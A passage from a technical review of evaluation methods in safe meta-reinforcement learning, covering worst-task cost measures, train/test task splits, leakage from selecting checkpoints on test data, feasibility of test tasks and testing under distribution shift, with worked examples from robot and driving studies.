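The average over the worst share of tasks is still biased, but the bias doesn't keep growing with the number of tasks. In the example, the average over the worst 20% is about 27 for both 30 and 1,000 tasks, whereas the maximum rises from 30 to 36. Averaging over a smaller share gives a larger bias. The worst 5% of a large test set would average about 30, as high as the maximum over 30 tasks.

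Greenberg and colleagues used the measure to compare agents on reward rather than cost, so the worst tasks are those with the lowest rewards. Their method, RoML, finds the tasks on which the agent does badly during meta-training and presents them more often. They added it to two existing algorithms in 18 experiments with simulated robots, and evaluated the agents on 1,000 test tasks with 30 seeds. RoML improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 experiments, for example from 1,072 to 1,259 for HalfCheetah robots of varying mass. The average over all tasks improved in only five experiments, so reporting only that average would have hidden most of the benefit.

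A simpler experiment shows that agents trained on the two summaries can behave very differently. An agent has to reach a target either by a short route over an exposed bridge or by a longer, sheltered route. Rain makes the bridge slippery, and how hard it rains varies between tasks. An agent trained for average reward learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell off, while agents trained for the worst 1% of tasks took the longer route.

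The share has to suit the size of the test set. The worst 5% of 1,000 tasks is 50 tasks, but the worst 5% of 30 is only one or two, so their average is hardly different from the maximum. With 30 tasks, a share of 20% averages over the worst six.

This measure also differs from the CVaR of episode costs, although the formula is the same, because Greenberg and colleagues first average the episodes within each task and then take the worst tasks. Suppose 10% of a study's episodes have a cost of 200 and the rest have a cost of 0. If the costly episodes are spread evenly over 100 tasks, every task, including the worst 10%, has an average cost of 20. If they all come from ten tasks, the worst 10% of tasks have an average cost of 200. The CVaR over episodes is 200 in both cases. The measure over tasks therefore picks out kitchens where the robot is always dangerous, but misses a robot that is occasionally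 dangerous in every kitchen.

### The order of averaging and taking the maximum

Many studies average over one dimension of the record, such as tasks, and take the maximum over another, such as adaptation steps. The result then depends on which operation comes first. The following example gives the costs for two tasks over two adaptation steps, with a limit of 25.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Highest on this task |
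|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Task 2 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Average over tasks | 25 | 25 | |

The average of the two task maxima is 40. The maximum of the two step averages is 25, which just meets the limit, although the agent reached a cost of 40 on both tasks. The maximum of the averages never exceeds the average of the maxima, and the two are equal only if a single step has the highest cost on every task. In the invented comparison, both calculations give 52.5 for Method A because its cost is highest at step 0 on all four tasks.

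A curve of average cost against adaptation step gives only the lower figure, the maximum of the averages. It doesn't show whether individual tasks had higher peaks at different times. This could happen in gradient-based adaptation. On the two tasks for which Daaboul and colleagues give figures, C-MAML was over the limit from the start on one and exceeded it only later on the other. To measure how bad adaptation gets on a typical task, a study should find the peak on each task first and then average the peaks.

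The same question arises with seeds. Suppose researchers train three agents from different seeds and test each on the same three tasks. Each agent has a cost of 40 on a different task and 10 on the other two. If the researchers average over seeds first, every task has a cost of 20, so the worst-task cost is also 20. If they first find each agent's worst-task cost and then average over seeds, the result is 40.

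The first figure shows whether any task is hard for the training method in general, while the second shows how badly a trained agent does on its own worst task. The second is closer to deployment, where an engineer releases one trained agent rather than an average of three. It is also noisier, because each maximum comes from a single agent's estimates.

Li and colleagues first average over three seeds in their task panels. An average of ten unsafe steps could mean ten for each agent, or 30 for one agent and none for the other two. They also shade one standard deviation on either side of the average, which would be zero in the first case and more than ten in the second, so a reader can tell the two cases apart on the five tasks that have a panel.

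## Splitting tasks into training and test sets

An average or maximum over test tasks describes the agent's behaviour only on those tasks. How well it predicts behaviour on other tasks depends on how the test tasks relate to the training tasks. A robot that satisfies its safety constraints in the ten kitchens where it trained may have learned to handle new kitchens or only those ten.

### Four kinds of split

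*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) classifies tests by where the test tasks lie relative to the training tasks. The table illustrates the survey's main distinctions using a running robot's target speed.

| Test tasks | Example | Tasks on which a low test cost is evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|
| The training tasks | Train and test at speeds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 | Those three tasks |
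| New draws from the same distribution | Train and test at random speeds from 0 to 3 | Other tasks from that distribution |
| Gaps inside the training range | Train at 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, test at 1 to 2 | Tasks between familiar ones |
| Values outside the training range | Train at 0 to 2, test at 2 to 3 | Tasks about that far outside, in that direction |

Testing an agent on its training tasks is reasonable if it will face the same tasks after deployment, as a factory robot with ten fixed jobs would. Two benchmarks in Meta-World, a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm, work this way. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), MT10 and MT50 test an agent on the same 10 or 50 tasks it trained on.

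Li and colleagues' forwards-and-backwards environment, HalfCheetah-Fwd-Back, also uses the same two tasks for meta-training and meta-testing. The experiment shows whether an agent that isn't told the direction can work it out. But the speed limit is the same in both directions, so guessing wrong lowers the agent's reward without making it unsafe. The near-zero violations therefore show that the agent learned to respect one fixed speed limit, but not that it can adapt safely to an unfamiliar task. One advantage of this environment is that the two tasks make up the whole distribution, so there are no untested tasks on which the agent might violate the limit.

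The most common choice is to draw new test tasks from the training distribution. Li and colleagues do this in their other environment. Ni and Kamgarpour also do it, and their guarantee assumes it. The test tasks are then a random sample, so their average cost is an unbiased estimate of the average over the whole distribution. The other three designs lack this property unless the tasks encountered after deployment follow the same distribution as the test tasks.

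A new draw can still be almost identical to a training task. With 100 training speeds drawn at random between 0 and 3, a new target speed is on average about 0.015 from the nearest one. The 2021 survey calls this a weak test of generalisation because it detects little beyond memorisation. It still recommends the test as the standard for reinforcement learning in general, because the older practice was to test on the training environment itself.

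Testing on tasks from a gap inside the training range is harder. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) trains a HalfCheetah robot at target speeds of 0 to 0.5 and 3 to 3.5, then tests it at five speeds from 0.75 to 2.75. The experiment has no safety constraint, but if it had a speed limit of 1.5, every training target would be far below or far above the limit, and the agent would first encounter a target close to it in the meta-test.

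A gap can also be a missing combination of values. In the survey's example, some training tasks vary friction between 0.5 and 1 and keep gravity at 1, while the others vary gravity over the same range and keep friction at 1. A test task with both at 0.5 uses values that appear in training, but never together. A robot that brakes safely under either low friction or low gravity alone might still slide into a hazard when both are low.

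According to the survey, values outside the training range are probably harder than gaps within it, and standard methods are unlikely to cope with them without prior knowledge or online adaptation. Results vary by method. *Task-Aware Virtual Training* reports success rates for a simulated arm reaching for a goal. MAML succeeded in 97% of attempts when training and test goals came from the same region, 56% when the test goals lay in an inner region left out of training, and 48% when it trained on the inner region and was tested outside it. VariBAD, which infers the task from its history, succeeded in 73%, 82% and 82% of attempts in the same three cases.

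These three tests use different goals, so the success rates depend on the goals' difficulty as well as their distance from the training goals. To help separate these effects, the paper's tests with running robots include an "oracle", an agent trained on both the training and test tasks. If the oracle also does badly, the test tasks are hard even for an agent that has practised them. A safety study could use such an agent's constraint violations in the same way.

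Some tasks differ in kind, so they can't be ordered or given a range. Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 benchmarks train an agent on 10 or 45 manipulation skills, such as closing a drawer, and test it on five others. Each skill has many variants with different goal or object positions. An agent can do well on new variants and fail on new skills. The method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) matched ordinary meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training skills of ML45 but failed on the five held-out ones. *METTA* plots the success rates for new variants and new skills separately. A safety study with both kinds of test task should also report cost separately for each, because one average would hide which kind caused the violations.

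### Separated ranges in Cho and Sun

Cho and Sun provide the clearest example in safe meta-reinforcement learning of testing outside the training range. They built three environments. In Point-Circle, a simple robot earns reward for running in a circle and must stay between walls. It can pass through the walls, but doing so incurs a cost. Car-Circle-Hazard replaces the robot with a car and adds hazards. In Point-Button, the robot must touch one button while avoiding other buttons and hazards. The agent trains on tasks with parameters drawn uniformly from one set of ranges, and the meta-test uses a different set of ranges.

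| Environment | Parameter | Training | Test | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Circle | Circle radius | 1.0–1.5 | 2.0–2.5 | Gap of 0.5 |
| Point-Circle | Wall scale | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 | Meet at 0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Circle radius | 0.7–1.0 | 1.2–1.5 | Gap of 0.2 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Wall scale | 0.65–0.75 | 0.55–0.65 | Meet at 0.65 |
| Car-Circle-Hazard | Hazards | 3–7 | 7–12 | Share 7 |
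| Car-Circle-Hazard | Cost limit | 10 | 5 | Tighter |
| Point-Button | Buttons | 3–6 | 6–10 | Share 6 |
| Point-Button | Hazards | 3–6 | 6–10 | Share 6 |
| Point-Button | Range in which objects appear | 1.75–2.0 | 2.5–3.0 | Gap of 0.5 |

For several parameters, the training and test ranges share an endpoint. In Car-Circle-Hazard, for example, one in five training tasks and one in six test tasks have exactly seven hazards, if every whole number in a range is equally likely. However, no test task can repeat a training task, because each environment has at least one parameter with a gap between its training and test ranges.

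The distance from the centre to a wall is the circle's radius times the wall scale. For Point-Circle, it ranges from 0.65 × 1.0 = 0.65 to 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 in training, and from 0.55 × 2.0 = 1.10 to 0.65 × 2.5 = 1.625 in the meta-test. The walls are therefore farther out in the meta-test, although the ranges overlap slightly, between 1.10 and 1.125. For the car, the distance ranges from 0.455 to 0.75 in training and from 0.66 to 0.975 in the meta-test.

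This makes one kind of policy safer. A robot that learned to stay within 0.65 of the centre would never cross a wall in the meta-test, even if it didn't adapt at all. But the circle grows faster than the distance to the walls, so the walls cut off more of it. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, the standard version of the task, the easier of the two constrained levels has two walls. The share of the circle that lies beyond two walls is

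2 × arccos(s) / π,

where s is the wall scale. This gives 46% to 55% in training and 55% to 63% in the meta-test. The harder level has four walls, which put the entire circle out of bounds whenever s is below 0.71, as it is in every test task.

Staying safe also means giving up more reward in the meta-test. In the standard task, the reward at each time step is the robot's speed around the centre divided by 1 + g, where g is its distance from the circle. A robot can stay safe by running around a smaller circle that just touches the walls, which makes g equal to (1 − s) times the original circle's radius. At the same speed, it would earn 66% to 80% of the full reward in training but only 47% to 59% in the meta-test. If Cho and Sun kept this reward, the test tasks are harder for an agent that follows the circle closely and easier for one that stays near the centre. Readers need their reward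 curves to tell whether a low cost came from good adaptation or from staying near the centre.

The effects of the other changes are also less clear than they look. In Car-Circle-Hazard, the midpoint of the range for the number of hazards rises from 5 to 9.5. This nearly doubles their density if they appear within a fixed area, but lowers it by about a quarter if that area grows with the circle. In Point-Button, the midpoints for buttons and hazards both rise from 4.5 to 8, but the area in which they appear more than doubles, so the density falls by 17%. The robot has more objects to avoid but more room between them, and it probably has to travel further.

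Only the tighter cost limit is certain to make the constraint harder to meet. Adapting to it also depends least on what the agent learned in meta-training. Constrained policy optimisation, which Cho and Sun use for adaptation, calculates each update using the difference between the measured cost and the limit. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 changes that difference directly, so the update rule responds to the new limit even if the starting policy doesn't.

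Cho and Sun compared their method, Meta-CPO, with Meta-TRPO, a meta-learning method without constraints, and with CPO and TRPO, which learn without meta-training. They trained each method with three seeds and plotted the mean and standard error. TRPO earned high rewards but violated the constraints heavily, and CPO was unstable in the meta-test. On Car-Circle-Hazard, Meta-CPO met the limit of 5 after adaptation, while the other methods were unstable or failed.

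Meta-CPO adapted to circles larger than any it had trained on, which supports a stronger claim than tests on new draws from the training ranges would have. The results don't show which change caused the other methods to fail, since the radius, walls, hazards and limit all changed at once on the car task. The number of test tasks isn't given. Changing one parameter at a time would show which changes the agent can handle, but would take more runs.

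The training curves are a poor baseline for the test curves. According to the guide to the code, *Meta CPO*, the agent trains in randomly varied environments, but the code measures its training performance in a single fixed one. New tasks drawn from the training ranges would be a better baseline.

### Similar and dissimilar tasks

Two studies that both test on newly drawn tasks can differ a lot in difficulty, because one task distribution may be much wider than the other. Khattar and colleagues varied the width by using high-similarity and low-similarity versions of four environments.

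| Environment | Tasks | High similarity | Low similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 10 | A random 4 × 4 grid, with each tile frozen with probability 0.7, and nine grids that each differ from it by one tile | Random grids, with the probability of a frozen tile between 0.3 and 0.7 |
| Acrobot | 50 | Noise with variance 0.1 added to link masses, centres of gravity and cost limits | Noise with variance 0.3 |
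| HalfCheetah | 100 | Target speed from 0.35 to 0.65 m/s | Target speed from 0 to 1 m/s |
| Humanoid | 250 | Walking direction from −π/4 to π/4 | Walking direction from −π/4 to π/4 |

The cost also differs between environments. The HalfCheetah robot must keep its head near a set height, and the Humanoid robot must hold its arms near set angles.

The printed ranges for Humanoid are identical, so the two conditions, as described, are the same experiment. A difference between their results therefore can't be attributed to task similarity.

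In the other three environments, testing only on similar tasks would have shown almost no safety benefit from meta-learning over copying an old policy. One baseline starts from a policy trained on a single earlier task. On the high-similarity versions of Frozen Lake, Acrobot and HalfCheetah, it did about as well as Khattar and colleagues' method. On the low-similarity version of HalfCheetah, it could earn high rewards but didn't satisfy the constraint within ten steps.

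The experimenter also has to check for duplicates when the task family is small and discrete, because an independent draw would often repeat a task the agent had already seen. A 4 × 4 grid, for example, has at most 16 variants that differ from it by one tile, and the high-similarity version of Frozen Lake uses nine of them.

### Leakage from the test tasks

Separate test tasks lose much of their value if researchers use them to make decisions about the agent. Machine-learning researchers call this leakage, a term that also covers other ways test information can reach a model. Leakage is widespread. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected 20 papers that documented errors affecting 329 studies across 17 scientific fields. All 20 papers reported some form of leakage.

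Leakage can happen without any training on test tasks. A researcher might try several learning rates and keep the one with the lowest test cost, or save the agent at 20 points during meta-training and report the checkpoint that did best on the test tasks.

Reporting the checkpoint with the lowest measured cost makes the agent's cost look too low. Suppose the agent's true cost is 30 at all 20 checkpoints, above the limit of 25, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The lowest of the 20 measurements will be about 24.4 on average, so the reported checkpoint would appear to meet the limit even though the agent violates it at every checkpoint.

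Running new episodes with the chosen checkpoint would correct this error, as it does for the worst task, but not a second one. If the checkpoints really do differ, the best one on these test tasks may have a low cost because of peculiarities of those tasks, such as hazards that mostly lie on the left. Its cost would stay low in new episodes on the same tasks, so detecting this error requires new tasks.

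The measured effect of selecting checkpoints on test data ranges from negligible to very large. *JaxNaviSim* (2026), a simulator for ship navigation, originally selected checkpoints on its test data, which covered October to December. Its appendix repeats the comparison, using October for selection and November and December for reporting results. On those two months, the original checkpoints scored only 0.19 percentage points higher on average than those selected on October, and the largest difference was 1.15 points. Several methods build on another trained policy that had also been selected on test data. Selecting on October data changed that policy in 8 of 12 runs, so three of these methods had to be retrained.

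Leakage has caused a much worse problem in image classification. Researchers in domain generalisation train a classifier on data from some sources and test it on others. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) recounts that most of the reported gains of specialised methods on the Colored MNIST dataset disappeared when researchers stopped using the test environment to select models. The dataset's test images differ systematically from its training images, so looking at the test data provides information that isn't in the training data. Leakage is therefore likely to be a bigger concern for tests outside the training range, like Cho and Sun's, than for new draws.

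A larger variety of test tasks reduces leakage from the test set. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) estimated this leakage as the gain in test accuracy from selecting models on test data rather than on data like the training set. The gain shrank as the number of test domains grew, because one setting rarely suits all of them.

Cho and Sun plot full curves over meta-training, as do Li and colleagues. These curves also help because readers can see every checkpoint, including the unsafe ones, but readers can't tell from them whether the researchers tuned other settings on the same tasks.

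### Validation tasks

The usual remedy is a third set of tasks for making decisions. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* explains that whole tasks must be divided among meta-training, validation during meta-training and the final test. Holding back a few episodes from each training task would not be enough, since the agent would already have practised on all of those tasks.

*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, follows this procedure. It selects the checkpoint with the highest success rate on validation tasks and uses the benchmark scores only for reporting. It selects baseline checkpoints the same way, so a baseline that gets worse late in training can still be represented by an earlier checkpoint.

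Reporting the last checkpoint avoids selection, but the last policy can differ considerably from the best one the agent had during training. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found this in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, and found the same for the best of the periodically evaluated policies. They recommend selection by validation within a fixed computing budget. Their study measured reward, but in safe reinforcement learning the cost can also swing around the limit during training, so how a method is judged may depend on whether training happened to stop during an upswing in cost.

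A good validation rule is to select the checkpoint with the highest reward among those whose cumulative excess cost on the validation tasks is at or near zero. This is better than selecting by reward alone, which would favour agents that break the limit, or by cost alone, which would favour agents that stand still.

When test tasks lie outside the training range, it is less obvious where validation tasks should come from. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes three options for image classifiers:

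- Use held-out data from the training sources. This reveals nothing about the test sources, but it may select a model that copes badly with change.
- Leave out one training source at a time and test on it. This imitates the shift, but it requires a separate training run for each source.
- Use data from the test distribution. The paper calls this an oracle and limits it to 20 queries per algorithm, with no early stopping.

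*OoD-Bench* (2021) adds a validation set that follows neither the training nor the test distribution. The clinical study similarly uses a validation environment between the two in some experiments. In Cho and Sun's Point-Circle, the training radius ends at 1.5 and the test radius starts at 2.0, so circles with a radius of 1.6 to 1.9 could serve for validation. They would show whether the agent copes with circles larger than those in training, without revealing the test range.

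Random seeds also need separate tuning and test sets. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning. They recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting results on another.

### Test tasks without a safe policy

A violation counts against a method only if some policy could have avoided it. Yang (2024), in *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, warns that the constraints may have no solution, so engineers need to find out where one exists before they use a policy. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) calls a state infeasible if it is unsafe under every policy, and notes that an episode may start in one.

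Some episodes in Cho and Sun's car task could violate the constraint from the start. Safety-Gymnasium's standard circle task places the agent at random in a square that extends 0.8 from the centre in each direction, but the nearest walls in the car's test tasks are 0.66 from the centre. If Cho and Sun kept the standard placement and two walls, the car would start out of bounds in about one in six episodes with the walls at 0.66. No policy could satisfy a state-wise constraint in those episodes, though the car might still keep total cost within a limit of 5 if it could drive back inside quickly enough.

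In a small environment, researchers can check directly whether the agent can stay safe from each state. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (2021) used a task with one robot, one goal and one circular hazard, divided the possible states into a grid and marked those from which no safe control existed. The agent sampled hardly any of the marked states, so staying safe was almost always possible.

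In a larger environment, a practical way to check whether each test task has a safe policy is to train a separate policy on it with plenty of data, no reward, and a penalty for cost. If the trained policy's expected cost is within the limit, a safe policy exists. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive, because a better algorithm might have found one. Using these policies to develop the method under test would leak information about the test tasks.

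A safe policy may also earn little or no reward. On Frozen Lake, an agent that never reaches a hole incurs no cost, but it earns a reward only if frozen tiles connect the start to the goal. When each tile is frozen with probability 0.3, the low end of Khattar and colleagues' range, fewer than one random grid in ten has such a path, even with the start and goal always frozen. They don't say whether they discarded the blocked grids. On a blocked grid, low cost shows at most that the agent stayed out of the holes, so the check should also cover whether a safe policy can earn a reasonable reward.

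Ni and Kamgarpour's theory uses two versions of feasibility, both named after Slater's condition in optimisation. The weaker one requires each task to have some policy that satisfies the constraint with a margin. The stronger one requires a single policy that does so on every task. A family of roads can meet only the weaker condition if half of them are blocked on the left and half on the right. Each road has a safe route, but an agent that can't see which side is blocked has no starting policy that is safe on all of them. Violations at step 0 are then partly due to the task family, but violations by the final policy are not.

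Researchers should run these checks before comparing methods and report how many tasks they removed. If they removed tasks after seeing where their own method failed, its results on the remaining test set would look better than they should.

### Stating a split

The 2021 survey recommends that researchers state exactly which protocol they used, since small differences can favour one method over another. The following template covers the points above, using Cho and Sun's Point-Circle as the example.

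| Item | What to state | Point-Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Everything that varies between tasks, including cost limits | Circle radius and wall scale |
| Ranges | Values in training, validation and test | Radius 1.0–1.5 in training, 2.0–2.5 in test; scale 0.65–0.75 in training, 0.55–0.65 in test; no validation range |
| Sampling law | Distribution, and whether parameters vary independently | Uniform; independence not stated |
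| Counts | Distinct tasks in each set | Five tasks per meta-training iteration; number of test tasks not stated |
| Overlap | Shared or touching values, including derived quantities | Scales meet at 0.65; wall distances overlap from 1.10 to 1.125 |
| Direction of difficulty | Effect of each change on cost and on reward | Walls further from the centre, but more of the circle out of bounds |
| Feasibility | Method of checking, and tasks removed | Not stated |

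The direction of difficulty takes the most work to determine because it can depend on the policy. A simple test is to run two fixed reference policies, one that ignores cost and one that is very cautious, on both the training and test tasks. If both policies incur more cost on the test tasks, the constraint is harder to satisfy there. The results would probably differ on Point-Circle, with the policy that ignores cost incurring more on the test tasks and the cautious one incurring none.

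## Testing safety on shifted tasks

Even when researchers choose and describe a test set carefully, the tasks an agent meets after deployment may differ from it, which is called distribution shift. Researchers can calculate some effects of this shift from costs they have already measured, but they can find others only by testing the agent on tasks that differ from the training tasks by a known amount.

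### A change in the mix of tasks

Suppose a delivery robot has a cost of 10 per episode on easy tasks and 65 on hard ones, with a limit of 25. If a share p of its tasks is hard, its average cost is

10(1 − p) + 65p = 10 + 55p.

On a test set with 10% hard tasks, the average is 15.5, well within the limit. In a district where half the tasks are hard, the average rises to 37.5, even though the robot behaves exactly as before on each task. The average reaches the limit when the share of hard tasks is p = 15/55, or about 27%.

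The mix of tasks can also change which robot looks safer. A more cautious robot with a cost of 20 on every task looks worse in this test, where the other robot averages 15.5. But the cautious robot has the lower average when more than 18% of tasks are hard, and it stays within the limit under any mix.

Average excess cost gives an earlier warning than average cost. The excess is 0 on an easy task and 40 on a hard one, so the average excess is 40p, where p is the share of hard tasks. That is 4 in the test and 20 in the harder district. The average excess is above zero whenever there are any hard tasks, whereas the average cost stays under the limit until hard tasks make up 27% of all tasks.

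The same calculation works for any number of tasks. Let q(i) be the probability of task i in the test, p(i) its probability after deployment and C(i) the agent's result on it. Then

average after deployment = Σ p(i) C(i) = Σ q(i) × [p(i) / q(i)] × C(i).

A researcher can multiply each test result by the weight p(i)/q(i), where p(i) is the probability of task i in the shifted distribution and q(i) is its probability in the tests, and then average the weighted results. If hard tasks make up 10% of the tests but 50% of the shifted distribution, the weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a hard task and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for an easy one.

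The weight is undefined if q(i) is zero, so the test has to cover every kind of task the agent will meet later. The formula also assumes that the agent's result on a given task stays the same after deployment.

Reweighting works for average cost, average excess and the share of tasks in violation. The worst-task cost needs no reweighting, because it is 65 under any mix that includes a hard task. But a reweighted average can depend heavily on very few tasks. In a test set of 30 tasks with three hard ones, those three would have half the total weight, so an error in any of their costs would affect the average five times as much as before.

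Readers can calculate the average cost for the mix of tasks they expect if a paper reports the cost for each kind of task, but not if it reports only the average of 15.5.

### Slower adaptation

A shift can also slow adaptation. In the example below, the agent's cost falls from 60 to 20 on both familiar and shifted tasks, but it falls by 10 per step on the familiar tasks and by 5 per step on the shifted ones. The limit is again 25.

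| Adaptation step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Cumulative excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Shifted task | 60 | 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 140 |

The agent exceeds the limit at four steps on the familiar task and at seven on the shifted one, and its cumulative excess is 75% higher on the shifted task. A study that reports only steps 0 and 8 would find no effect of the shift, because the costs at those steps are the same on both tasks. Reporting the mean violation size would not reveal the difference either, since it is 20 in both rows.

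If the cost starts at h above the limit and falls by r per step, the cumulative excess is roughly

h²/(2r) + h/2.

Total constraint violation during adaptation nearly doubles if the agent adapts half as fast, but nearly quadruples if its first policy exceeds the constraint limit by twice as much. A shift that makes the first policy more dangerous can therefore do more harm than one that slows learning.

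Slow adaptation is worse still if the task keeps changing. Suppose a new task arrives every five steps and resets the cost to 60. At the slower speed, the agent's costs on each task are 60, 55, 50, 45 and 40, so it never gets down to the limit. Its average excess is 25 per step, compared with 16 at the faster speed.

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, builds this comparison into a method called LILAC+. It calculates the ratio

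ρ = required speed of adaptation / achievable speed of adaptation.

The required speed is the forecast change in driving conditions divided by the number of time steps it will take. The achievable speed is based on the largest recent change after which the system returned to safe actions without using its emergency fallback. When ρ, the ratio of required to achievable speed, is above 1, LILAC+ tightens its safety constraints. The ratio is only as accurate as the forecast, but it describes a risk that a test on unchanging tasks can't detect.

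### Failures that reweighting can't reveal

Reweighting cannot estimate the cost on tasks outside the tested range. Suppose the tested kinds of task make up 98% of tasks after deployment and have an average cost of 15.5. If each unsafe time step adds 1 to an episode's cost and an episode has 1,000 steps, the average cost on the other 2% could be between 0 and 1,000. The overall average could then be between 15.2 and 35.2, so a small untested share can determine whether the agent meets its cost limit.

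An agent may also misjudge which task it is in. Moeini and colleagues observe that most meta-reinforcement learning methods that keep their weights fixed match a new task to a similar training task and act as if the two were the same. Suppose a running robot trained with hidden speed limits between 1 and 2 meets a limit of 0.8. If it assumes the limit is 1 and runs at 0.95, it violates the constraint at every time step.

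An agent that misidentifies its task can incur a higher cost, even if the task was in the test set. For example, if a sensor becomes noisier after deployment, the task keeps its weight in the formula because its goal, hazards and limit are unchanged. But the agent may now take longer to identify the task, and the cost measured for that task in testing no longer applies.

The LILAC+ experiments don't test for such errors, because the detector reads the traffic density, driving style and noise level directly from the simulator. Tomashevskiy lists inaccurate detection among the method's limitations. A researcher could measure its effect by running the agent twice on each shifted task, once with its own estimate of the conditions and once with the true values, and comparing the cumulative excess of the two runs.

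Many safe methods also rely on a learned predictor of cost or danger, which may be wrong in unfamiliar states. In *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to infer hidden conditions from the current episode and predict the next state, then used it to plan safe actions. Because violations are harmful, the training data contained few of them, and the model's predictions were less accurate in unsafe states. Giving unsafe examples priority in training reduced these errors without affecting accuracy in safe states.

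A-Lag penalises actions with a high predicted cost, which can differ from the actual cost. Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a fixed history, a larger penalty never raises the expected predicted cost. On Ant, however, switching the penalty on cut the violation rate from 21.0% to 18.4% but raised the average excess from 1.56 to 2.23. The predictor predicts cost only one time step ahead and was trained only on actions that its teacher took. Kwon and colleagues don't establish whether either limitation caused the increase. Comparing predicted with actual cost on shifted tasks, separately for safe and unsafe states, would help identify the cause.

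### Hazards that move from the centre to the edge

Moeini and colleagues designed their navigation tasks to test their method, SCARED, outside its training conditions. In the simplest environment, the agent starts at the centre of a 9 × 9 grid and cannot see the grid's 25 obstacles or its goal. Each step onto an obstacle incurs a cost of 1. The agent gets 50 episodes of up to 30 time steps on each test task and has to remember where it incurred costs earlier.

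During training, the probability of an obstacle in a cell is proportional to e^(−αx), where x is the cell's distance from the centre. In the test it is proportional to e^(αx), so obstacles are more likely near the edge. The distribution of goals shifts in the same way. The point and car robots have similar tasks in continuous space, with 20 episodes each.

Moeini and colleagues prove that the two distributions separate completely as α grows without bound, but they use α = 0.5. At that value, a single draw lands in the outermost ring of cells about 18% of the time in training and 62% in the test. Every cell has some probability in both distributions, which overlap by about half, so for one obstacle the shift changes only how often each cell is drawn. Whole layouts overlap far less because the differences multiply over 25 obstacles, so reweighting results from training layouts to estimate test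 results wouldn't be practical.

SCARED's reward rose and its cost fell over the episodes in every environment. Safe AD, which imitates recorded learning histories, adapted more slowly on the grid. With the point and car robots, its reward improved but its cost didn't fall. The main plots cover only edge-oriented layouts, so they don't show how much faster SCARED would have adapted to new layouts with obstacles near the centre. That comparison would separate the effect of the shift from the ordinary difficulty of a new task.

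Kwon and colleagues reused these environments and plotted the violation rate and excess cost for each episode. A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both dropped after the first episode in every environment. With the car robot, Safe AD exceeded its cost limit in 20.7% of episodes and A-Lag in about 16.4%.

They also tested a shift in the cost limit. Some agents learned from histories that all started with the largest limit, while others learned from histories with varied limits. Both groups then faced varied limits in the test. On the grid, training with a single limit raised the violation rate by 8.5 percentage points for Safe AD and 9.7 points for A-Lag. In the other environments, it raised average cost in some cases and lowered it in others. Studies that train agents under one limit should therefore treat a different limit as a shift, even if the layout is familiar.

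### Changing traffic

*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) tests a safety shield at several levels of shift. The Constraint Projection Safety Shield checks each action a driving policy proposes and replaces it if its estimated cost is above a threshold. The basic threshold is the remaining cost budget divided by the remaining time steps. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, it starts at 0.1. If the car uses 5 in the first 20 steps, the threshold drops to 5/80, or about 0.06. The shield lowers the threshold further in dense or rapidly changing traffic.

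Tomashevskiy ran the same fixed policy with and without the shield in four driving environments, each with stationary traffic and three increasing levels of change. The experiment therefore measures how well the shield protects a policy, not how safely an agent learns. Averaged over all 16 combinations, the shield cut the collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The highway results for each level are more informative than this average.

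| Change in traffic | Collision rate without shield | Collision rate with shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0500 | 0.0020 | 96% |
| Mild | 0.0930 | 0.0013 | 99% |
| Average | 0.0990 | 0.0075 | 92% |
| High | 0.1000 | 0.0095 | 91% |

The shielded policy's collision rate averages 0.0051 over the four levels of change, but it is almost twice that under high change. The shielded rate rises nearly fivefold from stationary traffic to high change, while the unshielded rate only doubles. The shield still prevents most collisions at every level.

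These figures may be unreliable. For the shielded policy on the highway, the paper's appendix gives identical standard deviations for the collision rate, a measure of proximity risk and the minimum distance to other vehicles. Quantities on such different scales are very unlikely to vary by the same amounts, so at least some of the error bars are probably wrong. The small rises and falls between neighbouring levels may not be meaningful.

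The LILAC+ study has a more useful design for adaptation. It tests a car merging onto a motorway when traffic conditions are stationary, when they change in ways seen during training, and when they change in unseen ways. But the main results table covers only the strongest shift. Over 30 runs from ten seeds, the car averaged 165.1 unsafe time steps without constraints, 4.76 with fixed constraints and 1.55 with LILAC+. Average reward was 178, 119 and 110 respectively. Separate figures for seen and unseen changes would show how much unfamiliarity worsens the results. Plotting violations against time since each change would show whether they cluster while the system is adapting.

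### From simulation to real robots

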